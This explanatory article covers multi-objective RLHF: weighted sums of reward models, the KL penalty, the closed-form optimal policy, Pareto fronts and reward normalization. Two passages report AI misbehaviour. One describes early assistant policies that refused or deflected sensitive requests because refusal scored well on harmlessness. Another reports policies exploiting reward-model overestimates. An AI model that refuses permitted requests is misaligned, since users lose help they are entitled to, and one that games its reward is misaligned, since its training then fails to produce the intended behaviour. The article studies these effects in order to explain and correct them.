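# Training Language Models on a Weighted Sum of Reward Models

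## What does it mean to train one language model on several rewards?

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, in which the model writes answers, another program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One score, or reward, rarely covers everything developers want from an answer, so they often use several, which might measure helpfulness, potential for harm, accuracy or length. The algorithm still needs a single number per answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that most training pipelines with several rewards get this number by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

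The weighted sum is easy to write down, but it is harder to tell how the trained model will trade one quality against another, how the weights should be set, and whether there are reasonable compromises that no choice of weights can produce.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard procedure for a single score is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. (Another language model can do the picking, a cheaper source of feedback that Wu (2025) surveys in *Sailing by the Stars*.) Developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the numbers to the picks:

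$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, people are predicted to prefer each one 50% of the time. If one response leads by one point, people are predicted to prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions, and two reward models fitted separately need not share a scale.

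The picks are noisy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that researchers at their company, Anthropic, agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is called the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm shifts probability towards responses that score well. With enough training, the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their comparisons in half, fitting a reward model to each half, and training a policy against only one of the two models. Up to about 150,000 training samples, both reward models' scores showed roughly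 the same improvement in the policy. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other.

For this reason developers penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. This KL penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies multiplied by a coefficient β. The divergence is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The value of β varies a great deal between projects. Bai and colleagues set it to 0.001, and their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically no more than about a tenth of a point. They suspected that it might be unnecessary.

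Two algorithms for updating the model recur in this literature. One is PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO uses each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline estimated by a second network, the value model. It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability so that a large change in one update brings no extra gain.

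GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), doesn't use a value model. Instead, the policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and their average score is the baseline. Each response's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores (from the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

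### Why developers split the reward

An overall preference between two responses doesn't record the faults of each. If one answer contains a false sentence and the other wanders off the subject, annotators may disagree about which is better even if they fully agree on what is wrong with each. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) made this case for long answers to factual questions in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They asked annotators to mark irrelevant passages, unsupported facts and missing information separately, and trained one reward model for each kind of error. Annotators agreed with each other more on the specific errors than on overall comparisons.

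Factuality may deserve its own reward because overall preference can favor inaccurate responses. In an example that Bai and colleagues wrote by hand, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent account of the Electoral College with the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the second response much higher.

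Harmlessness covers many different failures, and raters need to know which one they are looking for. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent, to follow 23 written rules, including bans on threats and financial advice. Raters tried to make the agent break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. The rules were meant to make Sparrow helpful, correct and harmless. Glaese and colleagues chose "correct" over the more common "honest" because their methods did not address honesty directly, a distinction that later papers do not always keep. Style and length are easier to score because a program can check them without human comparisons, and Sparrow's reward included a programmed term for conciseness.

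Another reason to use several rewards is that people want different things from a model. Zhou and colleagues observe that a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons represents an average labeler, who may not resemble any actual group of users. With separate reward models, a developer can keep them and change their weights for a different group.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues described the classic case of two conflicting rewards in 2022. They collected two sets of comparisons. In the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the second, they tried to provoke it into harmful behavior, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one set did significantly worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing relevant would be right half the time,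 so one that falls well below half has learned something systematically wrong for the other task.

The policies showed the same tension. At an early stage, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score and is easier to learn than being useful. The way they collected data made the problem worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful answer, so the policy learned what to avoid but very little about how to reply well to a harmful request.

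Bai and colleagues fitted one reward model to a mixture of both datasets instead of using a weighted sum of rewards. They partly corrected the overcaution by giving the policy a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The mix of training data therefore set the balance between the two qualities. Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) lists Bai and colleagues among those who combine separate reward models, whereas Glaese and colleagues correctly describe them as having trained a single one.

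One of their side experiments did use a weight, in the loss that fitted the reward model, where each harmlessness comparison counted up to ten times as much as a helpfulness comparison. Going from equal weight to tenfold reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). So part of the apparent conflict between the two qualities may arise because a small model cannot distinguish prompts that call for one from prompts that call for the other.

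In training Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues tested changes to both the reward and the training prompts. When they trained only on the preference reward, raters liked the answers far more often than the baseline's, but rule violations went up. Adding a reward for following the rules reduced violations, as did adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts, and doing both gave the lowest rate. Because the prompts also shift the balance between preference and rule-following, interpreting a result about reward weights requires knowing which prompts the policy trained on.

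### The weighted-sum objective

Suppose a developer has $n$ reward models, $r_1$ to $r_n$. The developer chooses a weight vector $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, with one non-negative number per reward model, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

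Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Training maximizes the average weighted score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The weights usually add up to 1, which loses no generality because doubling every weight has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain the weights using the example of a mining company. Each way of running the mine yields some expected number of kilos of each mineral. The weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the revenue. Similarly, a developer who chooses weights for reward models treats a unit of harmlessness as worth a fixed amount of helpfulness, however much of either the model already has. The analogy makes the method look a little better than it is, because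 reward scores have no common unit like the kilo.

A weighted sum is practical because its average equals the weighted sum of the individual rewards' averages. A developer can therefore add up the weighted scores for each response and pass the total to PPO or GRPO as though it came from a single reward model, leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Rewards can also be combined in other ways. Zhang and colleagues write the general objective with an arbitrary function of the rewards in place of the sum, and their own method multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term.

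The idea is older than language models. Vilfredo Pareto's way of comparing outcomes on several criteria dates to 1896, and by the early 1980s multi-criteria decision-making had its own literature. Reinforcement learning researchers extended the problem to agents that act over many steps, and Roijers and colleagues organized that scattered work in 2013. Sparrow brought the idea to chat models in 2022 under the label "multi-objective RLHF". Its reward added a preference score to the mean of the rule scores, and its developers trained it with A2C, an older algorithm than PPO. In 2023, Wu and colleagues gave each of their three error-specific reward models its own weight and trained with PPO. The same year, Zhou and colleagues used the abbreviation MORLHF for the general scheme, in which a developer trains a separate policy for each of many weight vectors.

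### Domination and the Pareto front

If the weights are known, one policy is enough. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which the weights are unknown and a set of policies is more useful. In the first, the weights become known only later, as when they depend on tomorrow's mineral prices. In the second, the people in charge may find it hard to state weights at all and much easier to choose among finished alternatives. For example, a new railway line might spoil a view, and nobody can say what the view is worth. In both situations, we need terms for deciding which policies belong in the set.

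A policy's reward vector lists its average score on each reward, taken over all prompts and the responses it gives. The attainable set contains every reward vector that some policy in a given class can achieve. The class needs to be stated because policies that can choose at random among several responses can reach averages that policies with one fixed response per prompt cannot.

One policy dominates another if its average is at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. A policy with averages (0.6, 0.5) dominates one with (0.6, 0.3), but neither (0.6, 0.5) nor (0.4, 0.9) dominates the other. A policy is Pareto optimal if no policy in the class dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of reward vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies. (Roijers and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the set of policies instead.) If the rewards measure what they should, there is no reason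 to settle for a dominated policy. Moving from one point on the front to another always lowers at least one average reward, and the definitions don't determine whether the exchange is worth making.

Papers describe the shape of the front in contradictory terms. With helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, and more of each being better, a front is convex here if any weighted average of two of its points lies on or below it. A quarter circle around the origin that bulges towards the top right is convex in this sense, but a curve that sags towards the origin between two good extremes is not. Some papers call the bulging front concave because it is the graph of a concave function. In papers that minimize losses, the plot is flipped and the same front is the graph of a convex function. "Convex hull" also has a special meaning in this field, as Roijers and colleagues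 warn in a footnote. It includes only the points that are optimal for some choice of weights, whereas in geometry it would include the outer points on every side.

The smallest case in which all this makes a difference has one prompt, two rewards and three possible responses.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Which of the three should training favour?

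## What does a policy trained on a weighted sum do?

With both weights at 0.5, A and B each total 0.5 and C totals 0.45, so training favors the two one-sided responses over the balanced one. β determines how strongly it favors them. Most of a weighted sum's effects on a policy follow from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective.

### The closed-form solution

Take a single prompt $x$ and write $R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ for the weighted sum. Assume for now that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Then what the policy does on one prompt places no limit on what it does on another, and we can solve for each prompt separately. Since the KL divergence is an average log ratio, the objective is

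$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The right-hand side moves the reward inside the logarithm. Its denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all responses. Call its total $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

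$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

The objective now equals $-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy appears only in the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this proof for one reward, crediting earlier work, and the same proof holds when the reward is a weighted sum.

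The exponential of a sum is a product, so the formula splits into one factor per reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x) \prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the policy trained on one reward as an exponential tilt of the original policy. A weighted sum applies several tilts, one after another. With a weight of 0.5 and β = 0.1, an extra 0.2 points of helpfulness multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{0.5 \times 0.2/0.1} = e \approx 2.7$, whether the response is harmless or dangerous.

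### The three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, and β is 0.1. Dividing the weighted sums by β gives 5, 5 and 4.5, whose exponentials are 148.4, 148.4 and 90.0. The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and we can divide each exponential by the total, 386.8. A and B get 38.4% each and C gets 23.3%.

At β = 0.01 the exponents are 50, 50 and 45. Only the ratios of the exponentials matter, so C is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, times as likely as A. Its probability is therefore 0.0067 / 2.0067, or about 0.3%.

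| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| 0.1 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |

C is the only balanced response, and a deficit of 0.05 points nearly eliminates it. The average rewards don't show this. At β = 0.01 the policy almost never gives a balanced answer, yet it averages almost exactly 0.5 on each reward, which is higher than C's 0.45.

A response that is likely under the reference policy can stay likely after training, but less so as β shrinks. If the reference policy gave C 90% and the other two responses 5% each, the trained policy would give C 85% at β = 0.1 but only 6% at β = 0.01.

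### Weights as exchange rates

Dividing the probability of one response by that of another cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Apart from the reference policy, only the difference between two responses' weighted sums affects which one the trained policy favors. If helpfulness has a weight of 2/3 and harmlessness 1/3, one more point of helpfulness makes up for two fewer points of harmlessness. The ratio $w_1/w_2$ is therefore an exchange rate, the number of points of the second reward that compensate for one point of the first. The rate's practical meaning also depends on how widely each reward's scores spread, as Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*.

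Because this rate is fixed, a one-point improvement counts equally whether it turns a dangerous answer into a borderline one or a safe answer into a slightly safer one. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) compares two responses with the same total. Both are helpful enough, but one is dangerously harmful and the other is within the acceptable limit. According to the formula, training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. If the reference policy gave the dangerous response twice as often as the other, the trained policy does too. Adding more rewards can make this worse, since with equal weights ten gains of 0.1 cancel the loss of a full point on safety. Developers who don't want a constant rate can reshape the scores before adding them, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues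 do.

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change the best policy, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. As Rafailov and colleagues prove, the constant multiplies the exponential of every response's reward by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor. This is convenient because human comparisons determine only the differences between scores. It also means that a reward has no influence on a prompt where it scores every response the same, however large its weight. If a harmlessness model gives the same score to every answer about the boiling point of water, the other rewards are the only ones that affect the policy's answer.

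### How the weights interact with β

Each weight appears in the formula only divided by β, so raising one weight alone changes both the exchange rate and the strength of the whole reward relative to the penalty. In the running example at β = 0.1, doubling both weights from one half to 1 has the same effect as halving β. It cuts C from 23% to 16% but leaves the exchange rate at one to one. If the weights always sum to 1, a developer can set the exchange rate with the weights and the strength of the reward with β.

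Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested how well this scaling describes trained models. The formula makes the ratio of trained to reference probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, so raising that ratio to a power λ should give the policy that training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. They applied an approximate version of this rule to a small summarization model trained at β = 0.1 with a reward for staying within a length range, and compared the results with models retrained at each new β. The two sets of models produced summaries of similar lengths. On a harder task, summarizing Reddit posts, the predicted and retrained models had similar win rates when another language model judged the summaries. However, they differed more as λ increased in how often they gave the human-preferred summary the higher probability. The formula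 seems to predict well for λ between 0 (the reference model) and 1 (the trained model), and less well for λ above 1.

β also determines how sharply the policy reacts to a change of weights. Suppose the developer raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers the other to 0.48. At β = 0.1, A goes from 38% to 46%. At β = 0.01, it goes from 50% to 98%. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive the general rule for a choice among a fixed list of responses. Up to a factor between 0.7 and 1, the speed at which the two penalized objectives move as the weight changes is

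$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[r_1(x,y) - r_2(x,y)\right]$$

The variance is large while the policy splits its probability between responses with opposite strengths. It falls to almost zero once one response has nearly all the probability, and further changes to the weight then have very little effect.

### Rewards that overlap

Two reward models with different names may measure nearly the same thing. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ give identical scores, their two tilts combine into $e^{(w_1+w_2)r_1/\beta}$, and the quality they both measure gets their combined weight. Suppose a developer adds an "instruction following" reward to the running example, and it scores all three responses exactly as the helpfulness reward does. If each of the three rewards has a weight of one third, helpfulness gets two thirds of the total weight. A and B were tied before the addition, but now A totals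 0.67, B 0.33 and C 0.45, and at β = 0.1 their probabilities are 87%, 3% and 10%.

When two reward models overlap only in part, the sum double-counts only what they share, which may be an error. Suppose the helpfulness and harmlessness models each give 0.1 points too many for every extra hundred words. With weights of one half, an extra hundred words adds 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 to the sum. A real improvement of 0.1 in helpfulness adds only 0.05, because it raises only one of the two scores. Length therefore counts double relative to either quality. At β = 0.1, three hundred superfluous words would multiply a response's odds by $e^3$, or about 20. Averaging several reward models cancels errors that differ between them, but not errors they share.

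The same KL coefficient β also restrains the policy more when two rewards conflict than when they agree, because their weighted sum varies less across responses. If each reward has a standard deviation of 1 over the responses to a prompt and a weight of one half, and their correlation is ρ, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. This is 1 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones, and 0.32 at ρ = −0.8. At ρ = −1, every response has the same total, so the policy stays at the reference.

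To check whether two rewards overlap, a developer should compare their scores across several responses to the same prompt. Both rewards can be low on hard prompts and high on easy ones without counting anything twice, because a shift shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out of the formula.

### Combining separately trained models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the same formula to avoid training on the sum at all. Their method, multi-objective decoding, starts with one model $\pi_i$ for each reward. If $\pi_i$ is the best policy for $r_i$ alone, the closed-form solution can be turned around to recover the reward from the model:

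$$\frac{r_i(x,y)}{\beta} = \log \frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \log Z_i(x)$$

Putting this into the solution for the weighted sum gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{1-\sum_i w_i} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}$$

a result that Liu and colleagues also derive. When the weights add up to 1, the reference policy disappears and only a weighted geometric mean of the separate models is left. The user can then change the weights at the moment of generating text.

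In the running example at β = 0.1, the model trained only on helpfulness gives A a probability of 99.6%, C 0.4% and B about 0.005%. The harmlessness model gives the same probabilities with A and B swapped. C is rare in both models, but the geometric mean raises it to 23% because A and B are each almost impossible under one of the models. Tossing a coin to decide which model answers would leave C at 0.4%.

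The identity is exact under three conditions. Each model must be the true optimum for its own reward, all of them must share a reference policy and a β, and the multiplication must apply to complete responses. (Multiplying each exponent by $\beta_i/\beta$ corrects for unequal penalties.) The last condition fails in practice because there are too many possible responses to list. Shi and colleagues instead choose one token at a time, taking the token with the highest weighted product. This rule accounts only for how much the models agree so far. The exact policy would also lower the probability of an opening after which the models favor incompatible continuations.

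For models that fall short of the optimum, Shi and colleagues prove that the loss in the penalized objective is at most $2e^{C}L$, where $L$ is the largest error in any response's log-probability and $C$ limits how far the models have moved from the reference policy. They expect $C$ to be small because developers usually stop training early. But the multiplier $2e^{C}$ grows quickly, reaching about 40 at $C = 3$, and errors in log-probability can add up over a long response.

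The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with averaging the models' parameters and with retraining on the weighted sum, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models they had trained with PPO. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, their method scored 12.8% higher overall than parameter averaging. Compared with retraining, it generally did better on summary quality and faithfulness but worse on harmlessness and humor. The method always takes the top token, so it defines no distribution to sample from, and Shi and colleagues could not measure its divergence from the reference policy. Some of its higher scores may therefore come from drifting further from that policy. It also has to run every model at once.

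### How training departs from the formula

The formula gives the policy that training would eventually reach, but real training stops earlier. Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe a family of algorithms in which each update solves a small version of the problem, with a penalty of strength η for leaving the current policy rather than the original one. If every such update were perfect and the rewards stayed fixed, each would multiply the probabilities by $e^{R/\eta}$. After $T$ updates the policy would be the closed-form solution with β = η/T. With η = 10, a hundred updates would leave C at 23% and a thousand would leave it at 0.3%, without any penalty for leaving the reference policy. Training for longer therefore has a similar effect to lowering β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly remarks that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the divergence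 reaches a threshold.

PPO's clipping also limits the size of each step, but it doesn't change the optimal policy $\pi^*$. At $\pi^*$, the reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response to $x$, so no response has an advantage over another and there is no update to clip. If training stops before reaching $\pi^*$, clipping helps determine the final policy.

Limited capacity is a more serious departure, because a network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every distribution. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$ over the policies $\pi_\theta$ that the network can represent. This divergence is large when a policy produces responses that $\pi^*$ makes very unlikely, but much smaller when it omits responses that $\pi^*$ includes.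 *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the effect on very small models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Trained from eight random base models on a pass-or-fail reward, they produced outputs that nearly always passed but had almost no variety. Other models of the same kind were much closer to the target distribution, including one type that passed only 43% of the time.

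Larger models can lose variety in a similar way. Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse onto a single high-reward answer. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that under ordinary penalties a language model can still collapse onto a few kinds of answer if the reference policy already produced them. The protection is weak in the running example. At β = 0.01, the best policy divides its probability almost equally between A and B. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of 0.70 from that optimum, which multiplied by β gives a loss of only 0.007 points, but its average rewards are (1, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

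## Why must reward models be put on a common scale before they are added?

The weights determine how many points of one reward offset the loss of a point of another. But helpfulness and harmlessness scores usually come from two networks fitted to different comparisons, and the fitting does not put them on the same scale.

### No natural zero and no natural unit

If an annotator prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry loss for that comparison is

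$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss leaves an arbitrary constant $C(x)$ in the scores for each prompt, because it depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. A reward model could add ten points to every answer about tax law and subtract three from every poem without fitting the data any worse. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that two scores are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, a poem's higher score doesn't show that it is better than a program.

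A gap of one point always predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer, so the unit measures how consistently annotators choose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula relating gaps to preferences from a model of noisy quality judgments in which the scale of the noise is set to 1. Suppose annotators pick the more helpful of two typical answers 90% of the time and the funnier one 60% of the time. The fitted gaps are log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 points for helpfulness and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 points for humor, although the answers may differ just as much in humor as in helpfulness.

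Collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone are not enough to separate the size of a quality difference from the attention annotators paid to it. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in estimating reward weights from people's choices, because doubling all the weights and the noise together predicts the same choices.

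The length of training also affects the spread. If a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, from 0.127 at two points to 0.018 at four and 0.0003 at eight. A reward model that ranks all its training pairs correctly can therefore always lower its loss by doubling every score. The scores stop growing only because training ends or because of regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters.

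Developers also fit different reward models to different data. For its *Llama 2* language models (2023), Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Half of the helpfulness model's data was Meta's own helpfulness comparisons, while 90% of the safety model's data was safety and harmlessness comparisons. The loss also included a margin that depended on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. A margin of one point widens the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores by one point, so margins stretch the scale too.

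Even reward models trained the same way give different scores to the same response. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and compared their scores for the same responses on a scale from 1 to 20. For responses that annotators had preferred, the median variance across the ten models was 3.81 on chat prompts and 5.14 on safety prompts, or standard deviations of about 2.0 and 2.3 points. Part of this variance could come from constant offsets between models, which wouldn't affect training on a weighted sum, but the score differences between responses also varied across models.

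### Effective weights

Suppose that among responses to the same prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer gives each reward a weight of one half, intending to treat them equally. A reward's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by its standard deviation, so helpfulness has an effective weight of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and harmlessness has one of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a ratio of 8 to 1.

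If the two rewards are uncorrelated, their sum has a correlation of 0.99 with helpfulness and only 0.12 with harmlessness. A response that is one standard deviation more helpful than average and three standard deviations more harmful gains 2 points for helpfulness and loses 0.75 for harmfulness, so it scores 1.25 points above an average response. At β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds relative to the average response by $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. If both rewards were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the same response would score 1 point below average, and training would divide its odds by about 22,000.

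Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of imbalance in *Two is better than one*, while training language models on math problems without correct answers to check against. One reward was the share of sampled solutions that reached the same answer, between 0 and 1. The other measured the model's confidence in its own text, on a scale that depends on the model's vocabulary size. When they added the two before normalizing, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy was lower than when they normalized each reward separately within the group of responses to a prompt.

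### What normalization changes

The usual remedy is to subtract a mean $\mu_i$ from each reward and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. If both numbers stay the same throughout training, the weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sigma_i}\,r_i \;-\; \text{constant}$$

The constant does not affect which policy is best, so normalizing has the same effect as replacing $w_i$ with $w_i/\sigma_i$. In the example, the developer could have kept the raw scores and used weights of 0.125 and 1. Normalizing with fixed numbers therefore can't produce any policy that reweighting the raw scores couldn't, but it makes the stated weights easier to interpret and to keep when a new reward model replaces an old one.

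Normalizing the rewards also changes the strength of the KL penalty. The standard deviation of the example's weighted sum falls from 2.0 to 0.7, so the same β makes the penalty almost three times as strong relative to the reward. A developer who compares raw and normalized rewards at the same β is therefore changing both the balance between the reward models and the strength of the penalty.

The common methods for rescaling scores differ in the statistics they use and in whether they are linear. A linear method multiplies each reward model's scores by one number and adds another, so some set of weights on the raw scores would rank responses the same way.

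| Recipe | New score | Statistics used | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed z-score | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | Mean and standard deviation over a reference sample | Yes |
| Running z-score | $(r-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ | Mean and standard deviation of scores seen during training | At each step, but the weights drift |
| Min-max | $(r-\min)/(\max-\min)$ | Lowest and highest score in a sample | Yes, unless scores are clipped |
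| Median centering | $r-m(x)$ | Median score of the reference policy's responses to the prompt | Yes, with the weights unchanged |
| Squashing | sigmoid or tanh of $(r-c)/\alpha$ | A chosen center $c$ and scale $\alpha$ | No |
| Rank | Share of sampled responses with a lower score | All scores in the sample | No |

### Fixed statistics

To compute a fixed z-score, the developer scores responses from the reference policy and records the mean and standard deviation of those scores once. The rate at which one reward trades off against another then stays constant throughout training. However, the standard deviation measures the spread of scores on the reference policy's responses, and scores on the trained policy's responses may vary much more or much less.

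A single outlier can also distort the scaling. Suppose a thousand scores have a standard deviation of 1. If one of them is replaced by a garbled response's score, 50 points below the mean, the standard deviation rises to 1.9, which nearly halves the reward's weight on every prompt. Clipping extreme scores before computing the statistics prevents this, as does dividing by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of the standard deviation.

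Min-max scaling is more fragile because it depends entirely on the two most extreme scores, which tend to be further apart in larger samples. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 5 standard deviations in a sample of 100 and 7.7 in a sample of 10,000, so the larger sample gives the same reward about a third less weight. Training may also produce responses that score outside the original range. If the developer clips these scores to 0 or 1, the reward no longer distinguishes between responses beyond the same end of the range.

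Centering on the median changes only the constant for each prompt, not the spread of the scores, so the 8-to-1 imbalance remains. Centering is useful before a nonlinear transformation. Wang and colleagues subtract a reference score, higher than the median, and then apply a log-sigmoid transformation. For helpfulness, they draw 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and use them to estimate the score that 85% of responses fall below. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that."

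### Squashing and ranking

A sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, compresses any score into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh does the same for the range from −1 to 1. Both preserve the ranking of responses on each reward but can reverse their ranking by total reward. If one response scores 6 and 0 on two rewards and another scores 3 and 1, the raw totals are 6 and 4, so the first ranks higher. After a sigmoid is applied to each score, the totals are 1.50 and 1.68, so the second ranks higher.

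Nonlinear recipes are also sensitive to the arbitrary constant $C(x)$. If two responses to a prompt score 0 and 1, their scores are 0.23 apart after a sigmoid. If the reward model added five points to every response to that prompt, the scores would be 5 and 6, and the gap after a sigmoid would be 0.004, about 55 times smaller. The reward would then have almost no influence on that prompt, for a reason unrelated to the quality of the responses.

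Glaese and colleagues used a centered sigmoid when Sparrow chose among eight finished responses. They subtracted the average preference score on a validation set from each response's score, applied a sigmoid, and multiplied the result by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the response followed each rule. They used the same average for every prompt, so subtracting it removed the overall offset but not the differences between prompts.

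Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, compared raw and squashed scores when training a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write floor plans for apartment buildings. The reward combined a reward model fitted to architects' preferences, whose scores have no upper limit, with programmed checks that score between 0 and 1. When they used the raw preference score, it reached an average of 28.7, while geometric correctness ended at 0.38 and functional compliance at 0.76. When they used tanh of the score divided by 3, the two checks ended at 0.85 and 0.95. They trained three times with each setting, and the raw runs varied widely, with a 95% interval of ±0.19 for geometric correctness.

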